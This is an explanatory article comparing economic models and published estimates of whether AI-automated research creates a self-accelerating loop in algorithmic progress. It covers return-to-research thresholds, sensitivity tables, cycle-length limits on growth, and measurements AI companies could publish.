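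(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

In Jones's symbols, the return to research is λ/β. If AI did all the research, its labour would rise in proportion to efficiency, so the other two terms would multiply to 1 and the condition would again be λ > β.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate each term:

1. **Return to research: about 1.** When growth is steady, this equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, but so have research staff and experimental compute, which gives ln 3/ln 3.
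2. **Capability gained per unit of efficiency: about 6.5.** They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's data, doubling the training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, which is 6.5 × ln 2. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
3. **Research gained per unit of capability: unknown.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Call it *e*.

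The condition is then 1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* must be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

For a rough value of *e*, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, so the estimate starts from zero uplift. Its end point is the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. This gives *e* = (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09. The three terms then multiply to 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs.

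They conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating in a self-sustaining way. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't contradict this, because the company's staff and computing power were also growing.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is especially uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, though they don't all cover the same parts of training. The table shows how the threshold changes with the growth rate if everything else in their calculation stays the same.

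| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Value of *e* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With tenfold growth, the estimate of 0.09 would be enough, and the conclusion would reverse. The first two rows come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that many algorithmic gains appear only in large models. If they are right, the 6.5 figure is also doubtful, because better algorithms would not be interchangeable with more training compute.

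Research effort may also have grown more than threefold in the past year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the share is. Including it would lower the estimated return to research and raise the threshold.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it covers only the staff's own work, not the computing power that research also needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share reflects how much labour contributes to research, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, and *e* falls to 0.03. The comparison is also slightly inexact because the staff were describing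 Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's employees have since raised their estimate to 12-fold. Over 16 points, that would put *e* at 0.155, just above the threshold. But the internal model they were using probably scores well over 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower *e*, and adjusting for labour's share of the cost would again cut it by two-thirds. A survey is not enough to show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

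Cunningham and colleagues expect *e* to be rising. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were of almost no use to researchers, so the step between them helped far less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An average over 16 points doesn't show such a change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, *e* would have been 0.15 over those nine points. OpenAI's increased spending on coding agents also suggests that *e* is rising, since a company would be unlikely to increase it so much unless it thought the agents were worth the cost.

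A second way to estimate *e* gives some idea of how far it has to rise. A laboratory can get more AI research by running a better model or by running more copies of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study of this trade-off to calculate that one index point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 percent more copies. If laboratories spend efficiently, *e* is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. For *e* to reach 0.15, that share would have to be about half the budget if the percentage is 30, and all of it if the percentage is 15. The trade-off may have changed a good deal since 2023, but a company could look up its own share.

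### Loops that sustain each other

The calculation covers a single loop, through algorithms. More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that improve the next model. In a 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues work out when a set of linked loops accelerates. They find that loops that would each die out alone can keep one another going, a result that Cunningham and colleagues build on.

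*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies similar mathematics to laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose every 1 percent improvement at either of two competing laboratories leads to a further 0.7 percent there and 0.4 percent at the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but together they turn each 1 percent into 1.1 percent, then 1.21 percent, and so on.

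A loop through algorithms and a loop through revenue could support each other in the same way, so the 0.56 figure may understate the strength of the whole system. But the loop through revenue is slower, because a company has to sell the better model, raise money and build data centres before the gain feeds back into the loop.

### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

Tadepalli objects that most of these models treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

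Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a chip can do. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less compute, but the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends on the kind of progress with the lower return, which must be above 1.

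Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 on the logarithmic scale the model uses. The ratio of these rates gives a return for efficiency of 1.07, so each doubling of research effort has brought slightly more than a doubling of efficiency.

The return for capability is harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The formula is

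*r*_C = *ksg*/((1 − σ)*g*_R)

where *g* is the growth rate of the time horizon and *s* is the share of it that comes from better software. The growth rate of research staff is *g*_R, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. The last symbol, *k*, describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. With the time horizon doubling every 131 days, the result is 3.45, far above 1.

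This margin is uncertain because the value of *k* comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while many research projects take weeks. The growth rate comes from METR's test tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. If the time horizon on real research doubled only once every 15 months, the return would fall to about 1. Naam analyzed agents' work at OpenAI and Google and found much slower improvement than benchmarks had suggested, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

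Tadepalli also drew 200,000 sets of values at random from the plausible range for each input. Efficiency passed in 56 percent of the draws, capability in 85 percent and both in 49 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose.

Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the growth of efficiency. The loop accelerated in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's value for this input is a weighted average of four conflicting estimates. A study of the cost of running open models gets half the weight, and using it alone would give a return of 1.36, which means clear acceleration. Using only the estimate that counts gains that don't depend on a model's size would give about 0.1, which means the loop fades almost at once.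 The return of 1.07 is a compromise between these results.

### Where the published estimates differ

The earlier work mostly assumes that AI already does all the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the feedback could then overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden also account for the initial speedup from full automation and how far software is from its limits. Tadepalli compares their estimates of the return to research with those of Ege Erdil and colleagues and of Ho and Whitfill.

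| Source | Return to research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | 1 to 4 | Speed of progress in several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | Computer vision |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 1 | Language models |
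| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | Mainly the cost of running language models |

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different fields, and chess programs and image classifiers may not have become harder to improve at the same rate as language models. The studies also measure different kinds of efficiency. Most look at the compute needed to train a model to a given level, while Tadepalli gives most weight to the compute needed to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips.

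They also disagree about what counts as research effort. Tadepalli's main estimate counts only staff. If experimental compute counts too, research effort has grown faster, and the return drops from 1.07 to 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Whitfill and Wu's results conflict on how much that compute matters, so there is no good basis for choosing between the two figures.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model doesn't fit in the table because it covers the whole economy, with AI as one part of it. Its condition for acceleration can hold even if the return to software research is below 1, provided that the loops through chips and investment make up the difference.

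Cunningham and colleagues' verdict sounds more negative than Tadepalli's because they ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work, whereas he asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have so far. Both put the return to research close to 1. It is quite possible that the loop is too weak today and will pass the threshold as AI takes over more of the research.

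### How the length of a turn limits growth

In the growth equation, any *r* above 1 leads to infinite efficiency by some date. Ord argues that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to finish a better system before it can help build the next one, so by any given date the loop has completed a finite number of turns, each adding a finite amount. Growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

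The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AIs do the research that makes computers faster. When computers double in speed, so do the AIs, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and all the later ones together take another six months. The table compares this with a loop in which every doubling takes two years.

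| Turn | Speed of computers | Years passed if every turn takes two years | Years passed if each turn takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32× | 10 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 20 | 3.996 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 4 |

If each turn of the loop takes a fixed time, larger gains per turn can't make a system's level infinite in finite time. Suppose a system starts at a level of 1, and each two-year turn adds the square of its current level. It goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after ten years. That is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite at every date. The matching continuous equation reaches infinity after two years, when the system that improves in turns has only doubled.

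For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the turns of the loop must shrink fast enough that their total length has an upper limit. If they do, even a small fixed gain from each turn is enough. Turns that take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length has no upper limit. The first 31 take about four years, and the first 12,000 or so take about ten.

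Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A new chip-making technology takes decades and a better method of pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but these rewrites soon stop producing improvements if the model stays the same. Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could keep shortening the months it takes to train a model from scratch, but Ord thinks the training time would reach a minimum at some point.

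He therefore expects a strong loop to go through several phases. Growth would speed up while AI replaced slow human work and turns got shorter. Once turns could get no shorter, growth would settle at a steady exponential rate, faster than before. For example, if each turn took three months and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year. Growth would later level off as the room for improvement ran out.

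Burtsev finds a similar limit on how quickly gains can multiply. If each gain leads to another 1.2 times as large, and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, the effect can grow by at most 44 percent a year (1.2² = 1.44). More staff and computing power can bring the loop closer to that limit but can't raise it. So a loop that has just passed the threshold could look like ordinary progress for some time. It might also drop back below it as research gets harder.

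Infinite growth matters less in practice than in the mathematics, because nobody in this debate seems to expect a real system to become infinitely capable. Ord notes that making progress ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year. That could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same.

Some measures can even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that succeeds on 99 percent of tasks fails about once in 100, and at 99.9 percent it fails about once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the number of tasks between failures is infinite, though the system may have mastered only one kind of work. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which could become infinite while AI still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

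### What AI companies would need to measure

AI companies have much of the missing information or could collect it. These are the main measurements that researchers have asked for.

| Measurement | What it would show | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research from a more capable model | Whether *e* is above the threshold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing | Cunningham and colleagues |
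| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether gains would continue with computing power fixed | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Cost of running leading models at a fixed level of performance | How fast the supply of AI researchers grows | Tadepalli |
| Research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI | How fast research effort grows, and how much of it is AI | Cunningham and colleagues |
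| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to progress | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Generation times for pretraining and for reinforcement learning | How fast the loop could run | Ord |
| Share of AI's improvements that reach the next model | How much of each gain the company loses on the way | Burtsev |

The spending figures would probably be the easiest to publish, because companies already know them and a percentage split would reveal little about their methods. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research.

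The first measurement is the most valuable for their condition and the hardest to make. They suggest a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could, for example, give a new model to half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest. If the new model were only one index point better, the company would have to distinguish a 9 percent gain from a 15 percent gain, which is hard when teams' results vary so much. A five-point difference would make this easier, because the company would be distinguishing a 1.5-fold gain from a 2.2-fold gain. Teams would also need time to learn what the better model could do, so a short trial might understate the effect.

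The trial would need to be repeated, because *e* changes as AI takes on more of the work. If a company ran it with each major model and published the results along with its generation times, readers could see whether the loop was getting stronger and how long each cycle took.
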